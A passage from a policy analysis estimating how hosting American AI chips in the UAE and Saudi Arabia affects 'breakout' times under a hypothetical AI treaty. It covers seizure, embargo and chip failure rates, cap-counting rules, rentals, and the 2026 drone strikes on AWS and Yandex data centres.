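A host would gain more from stealing a tenant's model than from secretly training its own. The previous section estimated that someone could copy the weights of a large model in about 13 minutes. If the tenant had already trained a model above the treaty's limit, the host would need no training run, and breakout would take as long as getting the model to work elsewhere. Encryption can prevent this theft, but only if the operator never holds the keys.

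### Seizing a foreign company's site

Soldiers could occupy a Microsoft data centre in a day, but the host would need longer to put the chips to use. Microsoft's staff could close the administrator accounts and delete encryption keys from abroad, perhaps before the host's engineers had logged in. The engineers would then have to reinstall software on thousands of servers and work out how Microsoft had set up the network. In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, they could draw on experience at G42 and Humain, which run similar equipment.

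No government is known to have seized a large AI data centre, so any estimate of the delay is a guess. If the host needs one month to get the cluster working and three more to assemble researchers and prepare the run, breakout would take about ten months with 35,000 chips. With 500,000 chips, it would take a little over four months, though the failure problem described above would make it longer.

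US export law gives the supplier only weak grounds to object if its chips are seized in the Emirates. The July 2026 rule in the Federal Register covers transfers within the country as well as imports, and exempts government agencies in both cases, so the Emirati army would apparently need no export licence to take over Microsoft's chips. Microsoft could still sue for its property, and BIS could rewrite the rule, but neither step would return the chips.

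Observers have worried since the deals began that a host might take over the chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warned that the host governments might one day freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers "or even try to seize control of the chips". When it was published, the US government had not settled the penalties for breaking the terms.

### What could the supplier do after a seizure?

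The supplier would learn of an open seizure within hours and could start responding at once. Leaving military action aside, the US government could tell American companies to withdraw their engineers and stop sending spare parts, software updates and technical help. BIS has the legal means to do so, because its licence requirement covers both the chips and the software and technology for them, and it could end the Emirati exemptions. The US government could also freeze the host's American assets and punish foreign banks that did business with it.

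The United States has a reason to react strongly if a host seizes a site, because later hosts would see that they could do the same if the first suffered little for it. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the Gulf approvals a blueprint for other countries that want American AI infrastructure.

But none of these measures would stop a run in progress. The software on the machines would keep working, and no published condition requires an off switch that the supplier could use from abroad. The host might also get help from Chinese engineers, who could help keep a cluster running even though they could not replace the supply of Nvidia chips. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that an Emirati government platform runs on Tencent's cloud and that Huawei is helping the Saudi government build a data platform.

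A cut-off would therefore have to work mainly through wear.

### How fast would the chips wear out?

Published failure rates vary widely. The lowest comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years. *SSH-Net* covers 19,319 of Titan's processors. For 1,127 of them the first failure was a lost connection, and for 3,093 it was a memory error. In total 22 percent failed, equivalent to about 3.5 percent a year, though some later worked again. Titan's chips were much older than today's, and newer ones may be less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a finding that memory errors occur about three times as often on an H100 as on the older A100.

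*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 of Meta's chips, 58.7 percent of them caused by problems with the chips. If each of those problems had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 10 percent of the chips in a year at that rate. The true loss was surely smaller, because many faulty chips work again after a restart or repair.

The highest failure rates come from IBM. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM found hardware in its AI clusters failed at 2 to 5 percent a month, and that many of the failures required repair by the manufacturer. A host under embargo could not get those repairs. The table applies each rate to the 190-day run, assuming that every failed chip is lost for good and no replacements arrive.

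| Rate of loss | Chips left after 6 months | Chips left after 12 months | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 percent a year (Titan) | 98 percent | 97 percent | 191 days |
| 10 percent a year (Llama 3, if every fault destroyed a chip) | 95 percent | 90 percent | 194 days |
| 2 percent a month (IBM, low) | 89 percent | 78 percent | 202 days |
| 5 percent a month (IBM, high) | 74 percent | 54 percent | 227 days |

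Even at the worst rate, the embargo would delay the host by little more than five weeks. The host could also keep some machines in reserve from the start and take parts from broken ones. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a training run on 60 servers that had hardware problems almost every week and kept going by swapping in machines from a reserve of four. The table may understate the damage from a failed network switch or cooling pump, which can idle many healthy chips at once.

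An embargo would have a much greater effect on a longer run. A run of 5 × 10^27 operations needs about 62 months of work from all 35,000 chips. If 2 percent of the remaining chips failed each month without replacement, the chips would complete only about 50 months' worth of that work before they all failed, so the host would never finish the run.

AI chips probably last longer than three years, even under heavy use. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* relayed a claim, attributed to an unnamed Google architect, that heavily used chips last one to two years and three at most. Goedecke's *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces the claim to what looks like a paid interview and offers better evidence against it, citing Titan's record and Google's statement that it still runs eight-year-old AI chips at full load. Even a three-year lifespan would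 leave the host ample time for a 190-day run.

### Why a host might leave the chips alone

A host that broke its terms would lose much more than it gained. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain aims for 3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2030. The 84 megawatts it has agreed with Nvidia are less than 3 percent of that. Humain also needs foreign tenants and outside investors to pay for the expansion, and few of them would stay after a seizure.

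The chips already in place would quickly lose value relative to everyone else's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* compares fleets by converting each chip into H100s according to its speed in 8-bit arithmetic. On that measure, 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100s, fewer than the 103,000 that Epoch estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The full 500,000 equal about 1.26 million H100s, which is slightly more than Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 and 72 percent of OpenAI's fleet at that date. OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in each of the two preceding years. If it quadrupled again while the host received no new chips, the host's fleet would fall to 18 percent of OpenAI's.

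The Emirates would also put their defence at risk, because Washington could withdraw the easier access to military items that it granted in July.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue in *How Iran Blew Up Trump's Gulf AI Deals* that the administration has given away all its leverage over the Emirates. They are right about the chips that have arrived, but they overstate the loss of future leverage, because Washington still controls access to later generations of chips and G42's approval expires in April 2027.

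However, an agreement to limit AI could weaken this leverage. If the agreement also capped the world's stock of chips, the host would have few future shipments to lose. Its rivals' fleets would stop growing too, so the chips it already had would keep their relative value for longer. And a government that believed a forbidden model would give it a decisive military advantage might accept losing both chips and weapons.

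### Do security conditions keep breakout long?

A host already has advanced chips on its territory, so even with security conditions it may be closer to breakout than supporters of hosting sometimes assume. A country without such chips would first have to buy them from China, smuggle them or persuade Washington to sell them, and it might also need a building to house them.

The Saudi case gives an idea of how long that takes. Humain and Nvidia announced their plans in May 2025, and the first Nvidia systems went into service more than a year later. Part of the delay was the wait for US approval, as Leber and colleagues explain. A government that Washington was trying to stop would probably wait longer.

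Suppose a host without chips needs 12 months to obtain 35,000 GB300s and can recruit its researchers in the meantime. Allow three months for recruitment in the other cases, as in the seizure example. For a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, the estimates are then:

| Starting point | Before the run | Run | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 chips under the host's lawful control | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
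| 35,000 chips at a foreign company's site | 4 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| No chips | 12 months | 6 months | 18 months |

Security conditions would have to add eight or nine months to the host's breakout time to offset the presence of the chips. Most conditions add no time, although they may reveal misuse sooner or deter a cautious government. Inspections, for example, do not make the chips run any slower. Foreign ownership and operation do delay the host, but only by about a month in this example. Foreign staff who locked the system thoroughly might add several more months.

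The effort that the Emirates and Saudi Arabia put into obtaining Nvidia's chips suggests that China could not offer them enough chips of similar quality. This weakens the best reply to concerns about breakout, which is that a host refused American chips would get Chinese ones with no American conditions. If a host could buy equally good Chinese chips within weeks, hosting American ones would hardly change its breakout time and would give the United States some means of detection.

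Reducing the number of chips the supplier lets the host's own companies hold will lengthen breakout more than increasing the frequency of inspections. With half as many chips, the run would take 380 days instead of 190.

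## Does hosting abroad lengthen or shorten the supplier's breakout?

The United States, which supplies nearly all hosted chips, could break an agreement on AI too. Chips abroad would speed up its breakout if they added to the chips American companies can use and the host left them running until the training run ended. They would slow it down if they replaced chips the companies would have installed at home and the host then cut off access. At today's scale, either effect would probably amount to weeks rather than months.

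### The arithmetic of losing hosted chips

Suppose a share h of the supplier's usable chips stands abroad, and the host cuts them off on the first day of a training run. The run then takes

1 / (1 − h)

times as long. If a quarter of the chips are abroad, the run takes a third longer. If 80 percent are abroad, it takes five times as long. The formula assumes that the supplier would have used every chip on the run and that only computing power limits its speed.

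The formula compares losing the hosted chips with keeping them. To find the effect of hosting itself, the comparison has to be with a supplier that never placed chips abroad. Suppose that supplier's run would take 12 months. With hosting, and a quarter of the chips abroad, there are four possible results:

| | Host leaves the chips running | Host cuts them off at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chips are additional | 9 months | 12 months |
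| Hosted chips replace chips at home | 12 months | 16 months |

If the chips are additional, the supplier has as many at home as it would have had without hosting, so a cut-off only returns its breakout time to 12 months. If they replace chips at home, hosting gives the supplier no extra computing power, and a cut-off leaves it with three quarters of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

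In practice, only some hosted chips will be additional. If half are, the run takes 10.5 months with the hosted chips and 14 without them. Hosting then lengthens the run on average only if the chance of an immediate cut-off exceeds about 43 percent.

A later cut-off delays a training run less. If a quarter of the chips were abroad, an immediate cut-off would stretch the 190-day run from the previous section to 253 days, but a cut-off on day 95 would stretch it only to 222. This assumes that the developer keeps a copy of the half-trained model at home. If the only copy were in the host's data centre, the developer would have to start again on day 95 and would finish on day 348.

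### Are hosted chips additional?

The answer has changed over time. In 2024 and 2025, the usual limit on AI computing power was electricity for data centres, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. At that time, a site in Abu Dhabi with spare power could run chips that would have waited for a grid connection in Virginia.

By 2026 chip supply was the tightest limit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, needs two to four years to build a new factory. Until then, Gulf money can't increase the number of chips made, so every chip sent to Abu Dhabi is one fewer for another buyer. CNAS gives the example of March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty stalled sales of H200s to China and Nvidia switched its TSMC capacity to newer chips that OpenAI, Google and other American firms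 had ordered.

The other buyer may not be American, though. CNAS points out that most chip exports go to American firms building data centres abroad. Executives who call chips their main constraint are already counting on those foreign sites, and without the sites their companies might run short of powered buildings again. So hosted chips probably replace chips at home to a large extent today, but not one for one. In 2027, when TSMC's chief executive expects supply to be able to meet demand, more of the hosted chips could again be additional to those at home.

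Chips that G42 or Humain buys for itself count toward the supplier's usable total only if American tenants rent them. If a chip they don't rent would otherwise have gone to Texas, the United States loses it from the day of the sale, even without a cut-off. The Emirates has promised to build or finance equally large data centres in the United States. These would add buildings and power, but the chips to fill them would have to come from the same factories.

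### Would a host cut the supplier off?

A host can cut the electricity to a data centre within minutes, but it first has to know it has a reason to. If an American company were training a forbidden model in Texas, a host in Abu Dhabi would see nothing unusual, so it would depend on treaty inspectors or intelligence to find out. On the timing assumed earlier, it would act only about a week before a 190-day run ended.

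A Gulf government would also hesitate to act against Washington, because it needs American weapons and future generations of chips. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that hosts could still gain lasting leverage over American decisions, because relocating data centres is expensive. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) compares this leverage to that of OPEC's oil exporters. It argues that hosts with even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI computing power could do real harm if they could credibly threaten to take it offline.

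That may be true of prices and customers, but the effect on breakout would be small. If the supplier lost 5 percent of its chips, its 190-day run would take 10 days longer.

The supplier could also make up the loss by reassigning chips at home. As of May 2026, frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A government determined to finish a forbidden run could take chips from advertising systems or customer chatbots, so the true delay would often be shorter than the one the formula gives.

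The delay could be longer if the supplier's largest cluster were abroad. Chips in one cluster exchange data far faster than chips on different continents, so a developer might struggle to replace a gigawatt site with the same number of chips scattered across America. Egan recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies and offering other partners less powerful computing. This would protect American companies from a cut-off, but it would also keep the American breakout time short, a drawback for anyone who wants an agreement to restrain the United States as well as its rivals.

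### Where American-controlled chips are

Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. Epoch AI, measuring by performance, gives a similar US share for that month and puts China at 15 percent. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses Epoch's cluster data, treats the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little data is public.

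Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a newer estimate, from October 2026, that uses customs records and includes the chips China makes itself. It estimates that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, leaving about 18 percent for all other countries.

Neither estimate shows who controls the chips. To find h, one also needs the American share of that 18 percent. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of them by investment value, and 56 percent of those with reported AI uses. If American companies also control every chip on American soil, the results are:

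| American share of chips outside the US and China | h | Length of a 190-day run after an immediate cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 48 percent | 11 percent | 213 days |
| 56 percent | 12 percent | 217 days |
| 100 percent | 20 percent | 238 days |

The middle row is the best available guess, but it is rough. Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf deals, and could not identify the operator for a quarter of the investment in AI sites.

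The Gulf deals would raise h only slowly. At the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year, American companies would install 400,000 in the Emirates, equal to about 1 million H100s. Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million H100s in May 2026. If 72 percent of those were in the United States, a full year of these Emirati deliveries would make up about 6.5 percent of the chips in the two places combined. Losing the Emirati chips would add 13 days to the run.

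American companies would need one chip abroad for every three at home for h to reach 25 percent, and four abroad for every one at home for h to reach 80 percent. No commercial plan comes close to 80 percent, and only a treaty that deliberately moved chips abroad would produce it.

Growth in computing power also limits the damage from losing chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the United States would make up for losing a quarter of its chips in about three months, and 80 percent in about 16 months. If a treaty also stopped chip production, the loss would be permanent.

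### The dispute over building abroad

Companies build in the Gulf mainly for speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large AI data centre takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

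American developers face slower grid connections and growing local opposition. In 2024, new power plants above 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, and took another 35 to begin operating. Brookings reports that some counties have moratoriums on new data centres. In the model, one more year of delay would drop the United States from second to fifth of the ten countries.

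However, an average lead of two months is a weak reason to build in the Gulf, and the estimate does not include delays from the war with Iran. Some American projects are much faster than average. OpenAI, for example, powered up the first phase of its Stargate site in Texas in 13 months.

The Gulf also produces less electricity than its reputation suggests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the region's production at just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year at full power, more than 5 percent of the region's output.

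They conclude that Washington should work with the Gulf states but not rely on them, because of their ties to China, their interest in surveillance and the danger of attack. They favour spreading data centres across democracies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries. Such hosts might be less likely to use American chips as leverage in a trade dispute, but more willing than a Gulf monarchy to cut off an American company that was breaking a treaty the host had signed.

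Supporters of exports worry more about losing markets to China. CNAS recalls that the United States pioneered the technology behind 5G mobile networks but let Huawei build them around the world. *Tokenpolitik*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, describes a contest over who will build AI infrastructure in key regions and cites a Chinese spending plan of $295 billion. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argues that American limits on partner countries could push them towards rival technologies led by China. Chavez sees the Gulf partnerships as possible prototypes for later deals and warns that time to establish them may be running out.

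The urgency seems overstated. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China will therefore struggle to equip the Gulf at scale for several years, which gives Washington time to insist on better terms. Exports may still be sound trade policy, but that is weak evidence about their effect on breakout, because a sale that wins a market can also leave fewer chips at home.

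### How would hosted chips count under a national cap?

If a treaty capped the number of AI chips each country may have, the parties would have to decide whose cap a hosted chip counts towards. Richardson and colleagues explain that several countries can claim jurisdiction over the same data centre: the one where it stands, the one where its operator is headquartered, and the one whose citizens use it.

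Suppose Microsoft owns and operates 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, and rents 60,000 to American customers and 40,000 to Emirati ones:

| Counting rule | Chips under the American cap | Chips under the Emirati cap |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 0 | 100,000 |
| Owner | 100,000 | 0 |
| User | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Territory and owner together | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Counting chips by territory is easiest to verify, because inspectors only have to audit buildings. But a country that had reached its cap could easily get around it by placing more chips in a friendly state, ideally one outside the treaty, and using them over the network.

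Counting by owner would close that route but open another, because a company can change its nationality without moving its chips. If G42 became an American company, all its chips would immediately count toward the American cap instead of the Emirati one. Companies do respond to such rules. SemiAnalysis (2025) predicted that the AI Diffusion Rule might not reduce total chip shipments by much, partly because the chips would go to big American cloud companies operating overseas instead. Owners can also be hard to identify, as Megaspeed's case showed.

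Counting chips by user comes closest to measuring who benefits, but the count can change within hours. An American company could serve Emirati customers on the day of the count and start a training run on the same chips the next morning. Inspectors would also depend on the operator's logs.

The best of these rules for limiting breakout is to count each chip under both the host's cap and the owner's, because either country might be able to use it in a violation. The national totals would then add up to more than the world's stock, so the parties would have to account for this when setting the caps. The rule would also discourage hosting, because a chip abroad would use up two countries' allowances. Inspectors could count more reliably if the treaty required countries to gather chips in declared facilities, as the draft on the website If Anyone Builds It proposes.

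Counting chips toward both the owner country's cap and the host country's cap would still not count them toward the tenant country's. If a Chinese company rented American-owned chips in Malaysia, the chips would count toward the American and Malaysian caps but not the Chinese one. The treaty would need a separate limit on renting.

### What does renting do to a rival's breakout?

Renting lets China use more chips than it has at home. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. If Chinese companies rented another 500,000 abroad and could use all 2.5 million together, a run that would take 12 months on the chips in China would take 9.6 months.

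Rented chips could slow a Chinese breakout only if China had bought or made fewer chips because it could rent, which seems unlikely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) finds that the American decision to sell H200s to China does not appear to have weakened China's drive to develop its own chips. If renting has no more effect than buying, rented chips add to the computing power China would have had anyway, and cutting them off would only return it to that level.

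China would also keep whatever it had gained before the cut-off. Suppose a developer needs 12 months to complete a run on its own chips and rents an equal number, which would halve the time. If the operator closes the developer's account after three months, the run is half done. The developer can complete the rest on its own chips in six months, finishing in nine months instead of 12.

Some of the gains would come before any violation. A Chinese developer could lawfully use rented chips for the experiments that precede a large run, and it would keep what it had learned even if its access were later cut off. It could also serve its ordinary customers from rented chips and keep its own chips at home free for training.

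Still, a rented chip is less dangerous to an agreement than a smuggled one, because the operator can switch off the tenant's access. If strict rental limits led Chinese companies to smuggle more chips instead, China would have more computing power that no foreign operator could turn off.

How quickly the supplier can end a rental depends on who runs the data centre. An American cloud company could close an account within minutes of an order from Washington. If the operator is foreign and uncooperative, the supplier might have to rely on investigations and blacklisting, which took almost two years in Megaspeed's case. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that limits on remote access require governments to manage the use of chips over time, not just block shipments.

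Under a treaty limit as low as 10^24 operations, even a fast cut-off could come too late, because a tenant could exceed the limit in little more than two weeks without reaching the threshold in the November 2026 rule. To enforce such a limit, the parties would have to approve large rentals in advance.

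## What have attacks shown about the safety of hosted chips?

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. More than six months later, Amazon still could not say when full service would return. The strikes showed that a government outside any AI agreement can stop hosted computers for a long time. It is less clear whether it can destroy AI chips in large numbers, because Amazon has not said publicly whether it lost any.

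### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On 1 March, "objects" hit an Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centre in the Emirates and started a fire. The fire department cut off the main power and the generators, according to an AWS notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. The next day AWS confirmed that drones had hit two of its Emirati sites and that another had struck near a site in Bahrain, as w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* reported. The strikes damaged buildings and power equipment, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

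AWS groups its data centres into zones, each with its own power, cooling and network connections, so if one fails, customers can switch to another. Zones in the same region are within 100 km of each other, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). They are far enough apart that a local fire or power cut won't disable them all, but an attacker can hit several on the same day. The March strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported disruption at several large banks and the delivery company Careem. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran computing for the US military there; AWS declined to comment.

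Bahrain eventually suffered the greater loss. A second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports what AWS told customers on 15 September:

| AWS region | Damage | Position on 15 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Direct hits on two data centres in March | AWS cannot recover data held only in one zone; repairs continue in the other two |
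| Bahrain | Near miss in March; second zone disrupted in April | AWS cannot recover data held only in the region; next update due in early 2027 |

Most customers had already moved to other regions, so their services recovered long before the data centres did. Moving is harder for a developer in the middle of a large training run, because few sites have tens of thousands of spare AI chips.

### Did the strikes destroy AI chips?

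After an outage, the owner can repair the power or cooling, or move the chips to another building. But if the chips themselves are beyond repair, the owner has to buy new ones, which requires the supplier's permission.

AWS's updates describe lost data and damaged infrastructure but do not mention AI chips. The lost data suggests that some storage equipment was beyond repair, but it is little evidence of whether chips elsewhere in the building were damaged. The lack of official reports of chip damage is not reassuring either, because DW reports that the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drones.

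Attacks in Russia provide better, though still incomplete, evidence about AI chips. On 8 October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit a data centre in Sasovo belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. The site houses two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI model, according to *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026). Both run on Nvidia A100s. Given the size of the fire, the two supercomputers probably did not survive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Three days later, drones struck the site of the third supercomputer, in Vladimir.

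The Russian opposition outlet T-invariant claimed that all three supercomputers were out of action. Yandex has not confirmed this, according to Centrum.cz's *Úder dronů na ruská datová centra*. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* (2026) relays T-invariant's explanation that the servers failed because Yandex cooled them with outside air, which drew soot into the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take up to half a year, and replacing A100s under sanctions could take years.

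If that account is right, a fire can disable chips that no drone has hit. An owner's ability to replace lost chips also depends on its relations with the supplier. Amazon can order new American chips after an attack, but a host that had seized American chips would be under an embargo, like Yandex, and might never replace the ones it lost.

### What makes an AI campus fragile?

AI chips stop working if they lose electricity or cooling, even if they are undamaged. A 200-megawatt site turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so if the pumps or chillers fail, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Backup generators help only while they have fuel and the site's wiring is intact. They also can't help if firefighters have to turn them off, as happened in the Emirates.

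AWS has not published repair times for individual parts. The table gives rough peacetime estimates.

| What the attack damages | Effect | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformers | The site loses its grid supply | Weeks with a spare; one to three years for a new one |
| Pumps and chillers | The chips shut down | Weeks for small parts; up to a year for large chillers |
| Network cables outside the site | Remote tenants lose access, but people on site do not | Days on land; weeks or months at sea |
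| Network switches inside the site | The chips run but cannot work together on a large job | Weeks to months |
| AI chips | The owner loses computing power until replacements arrive | Months to more than a year, if the supplier agrees |

War can lengthen these times. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some data-centre projects in the Gulf. An owner can protect itself by keeping spare transformers, pumps and switches nearby. But those spares would also let a host that had seized the site keep the cluster running for longer without American deliveries.

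Damage to outside network cables could cut off an American company that runs its Emirati chips from California, while the host's engineers in Abu Dhabi kept their access. Cutting the cables would therefore do almost nothing to slow a breakout by the host.

### Threats against the Abu Dhabi campus

Iran has threatened the Stargate UAE cluster in Abu Dhabi by name. In April its armed forces published a video with a map of the cluster's supposed location and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which is near an air base that hosts American troops, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. By March, Iran had 29 technology sites in Bahrain, Israel, Qatar and the Emirates on its target list, according to a CSIS finding cited by Small Wars Journal (2026).

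In October the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, extended the threat to hosts, warning governments and funds in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies, EnterpriseAM reports. There is no public report of an attack on the campus itself.

The Houthis, an armed group in Yemen aligned with Iran, are attacking Saudi Arabia. On 10 October a strike on Riyadh's main airport killed 13 people and wounded more than 300. The group attacked the airport 20 times in the first 11 days of the month, according to Geo News' *Saudi Arabia says Riyadh airport partly reopens* (2026). Geo News' *US may join Saudi strikes on Houthis after Riyadh attack* (2026) reported that the country's warning system issued no alert before the deadliest strike. If Saudi air defences cannot reliably protect the capital's airport, they may not protect Humain's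 chips either.

Attacks on American-linked targets in the Gulf had been rare for two months, but the danger had not passed by late November. Iranian drones set fire to an industrial site in Bahrain on 21 November, the fourth attempted attack there in about a week, according to Bahraini officials and CBS News reporting quoted in RedState's *Bahrain Interior Ministry* (2026).

### What would an attack do to breakout time?

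An attack lengthens breakout for whoever was going to use the chips. Take the 190-day run on 35,000 chips from the earlier estimate, and suppose that an attack comes halfway through, on day 95:

| Result of the attack | Day on which the run ends |
|---|---|
| No damage | 190 |
| Half the chips destroyed, the rest keep running | 285 |
| Whole site offline for six months, no chips destroyed | About 370 |
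| All chips destroyed and replaced after 12 months | About 555 |

A six-month outage delays this training run more than permanently losing half the chips does. An attacker who wants to stop a breakout could therefore do more by hitting the transformers and cooling than by destroying some of the racks. The figures again assume that the developer has a copy of the half-trained model elsewhere. AWS's failure to recover some data shows why the developer needs one.

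Under a treaty limit of 10^24 operations, an attack would have to come before the run or within its first nine hours.

The host would usually lose a larger share of its computing power than the supplier would. For the United States, losing a full year of planned deliveries to the Emirates would add only the 13 days estimated earlier. Saudi Arabia could have nearly all its advanced chips at a few sites, so a single successful attack might remove most of what it needs for a breakout.

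An outsider's attack on hosted chips would lengthen breakout times unevenly, which could weaken an agreement even though longer breakout times seem good for it. Suppose two rivals agree to hold equal numbers of chips, and one keeps 30 percent of its chips in the Gulf. If Iran destroyed those chips, the country that lost them would need 43 percent longer for a training run, while its rival would need no extra time. The weakened country might demand the right to replace its chips at home, or leave the agreement for fear of falling behind.

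A treaty member could also use an ally to attack a rival's chips and deny involvement. After another strike on Riyadh's airport on 11 October, the Saudi-led coalition spoke of an "unidentified projectile", according to *One dead in new attack on Saudi airport* (2026). The other members would have to decide how to respond before they knew who was responsible.

An attack could also hide a violation. Thousands of chips might stop responding to location checks at once, and their owner would have a good reason to move any that still worked. A host could secretly keep some of the chips that it reported destroyed. Inspectors could ask to see the remains, but they might not be able to reach the site quickly. Riyadh's main airport was closed from 10 October until it partly reopened on 25 October.

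### Air defence, bunkers and dispersal

Emirati officials are revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus to make it easier to defend. Reuters' sources expect the first gigawatt to go ahead with extra protection and the remaining 4 gigawatts to be spread across the country. Officials are considering interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground buildings. They may put the most sensitive facilities, including those with military data, inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned and that it keeps the details under review.

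Air defence reduces the risk but has to stop nearly every drone to protect a large site. If each drone has a 95 percent chance of being intercepted, independently of the others, the defenders have a 36 percent chance of stopping all 20 drones in an attack. If the chance of intercepting each drone is 99 percent, the chance of stopping all 20 rises to 82 percent. The true chance could be lower, because defenders can run out of interceptors during a large attack.

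If the host's army operates the interceptors and guards the bunkers, it will also be better placed to seize the chips. A bunker would make the chips harder to destroy if a treaty allowed that as a penalty. Inspectors can use satellite images to count the cooling units on an ordinary data centre's roof, but the images may show little of a data centre inside a mountain, so inspectors would need to go in.

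Dispersal limits how much one attack can destroy. If 35,000 chips are divided equally between five sites, losing one site leaves 80 percent of the chips. But KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA* points out that dispersal requires faster links between sites and makes it harder to use the chips as one supercomputer. If the sites could not work together at all, the 190-day run would take 950 days on the 7,000 chips at one site. Dispersal could therefore slow a host's breakout to a frontier model even without an attack.

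It would do little to enforce a low limit, since 7,000 chips could still perform 10^24 operations in about two days. Inspectors would also have five buildings to watch instead of one.

According to EnterpriseAM, nets and jamming are fairly cheap ways to protect data centres, while missile interceptors and underground construction are expensive and would make the data centres less profitable. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and some international developers say their boards have become more cautious about investing in the region. In Russia, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement that excludes liability for drone attacks, according to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*.

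### Can hosts make the risk tolerable?

Supporters of building in the Gulf think the strikes have not changed the basic case for it. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran tried and failed to make investors hesitate. Building figures partly support him. According to EnterpriseAM, construction on more than $100 billion of major AI projects has generally continued, and Microsoft announced in September that it would invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030.

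However, only $2 billion of Microsoft's figure was new money, and continuing a project is different from deciding to start one. By mid-September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at the Abu Dhabi campus, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. Sam Winter-Levy, who opposed large American data centres in the Gulf before the war, told EnterpriseAM that many companies were waiting to see what happened.

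Marks argues in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions* that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long defended. Governments would need to give data centres the same protection instead of treating them as ordinary commercial buildings. This is a sensible policy, but refineries are not safe either. *Coalition Destroys Ballistic Missile Launcher Used by Houthis* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reported that the Houthis attacked one in Jazan on 26 November.

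Defence ties with the United States both protect the chips and attract attacks. The Emirates' part in the war helped them win easier access to chips, and American weapons help defend the Gulf. But Iran attacked states that host American forces, and the Revolutionary Guards justified the Bahrain strike by citing American military computing.

A bank or cloud company that keeps copies of its data in another region may be able to tolerate the risk of an attack. The risk is harder to accept in an arms agreement that depends on each side having a known number of working chips, because data backups cannot restore that number after an attack.

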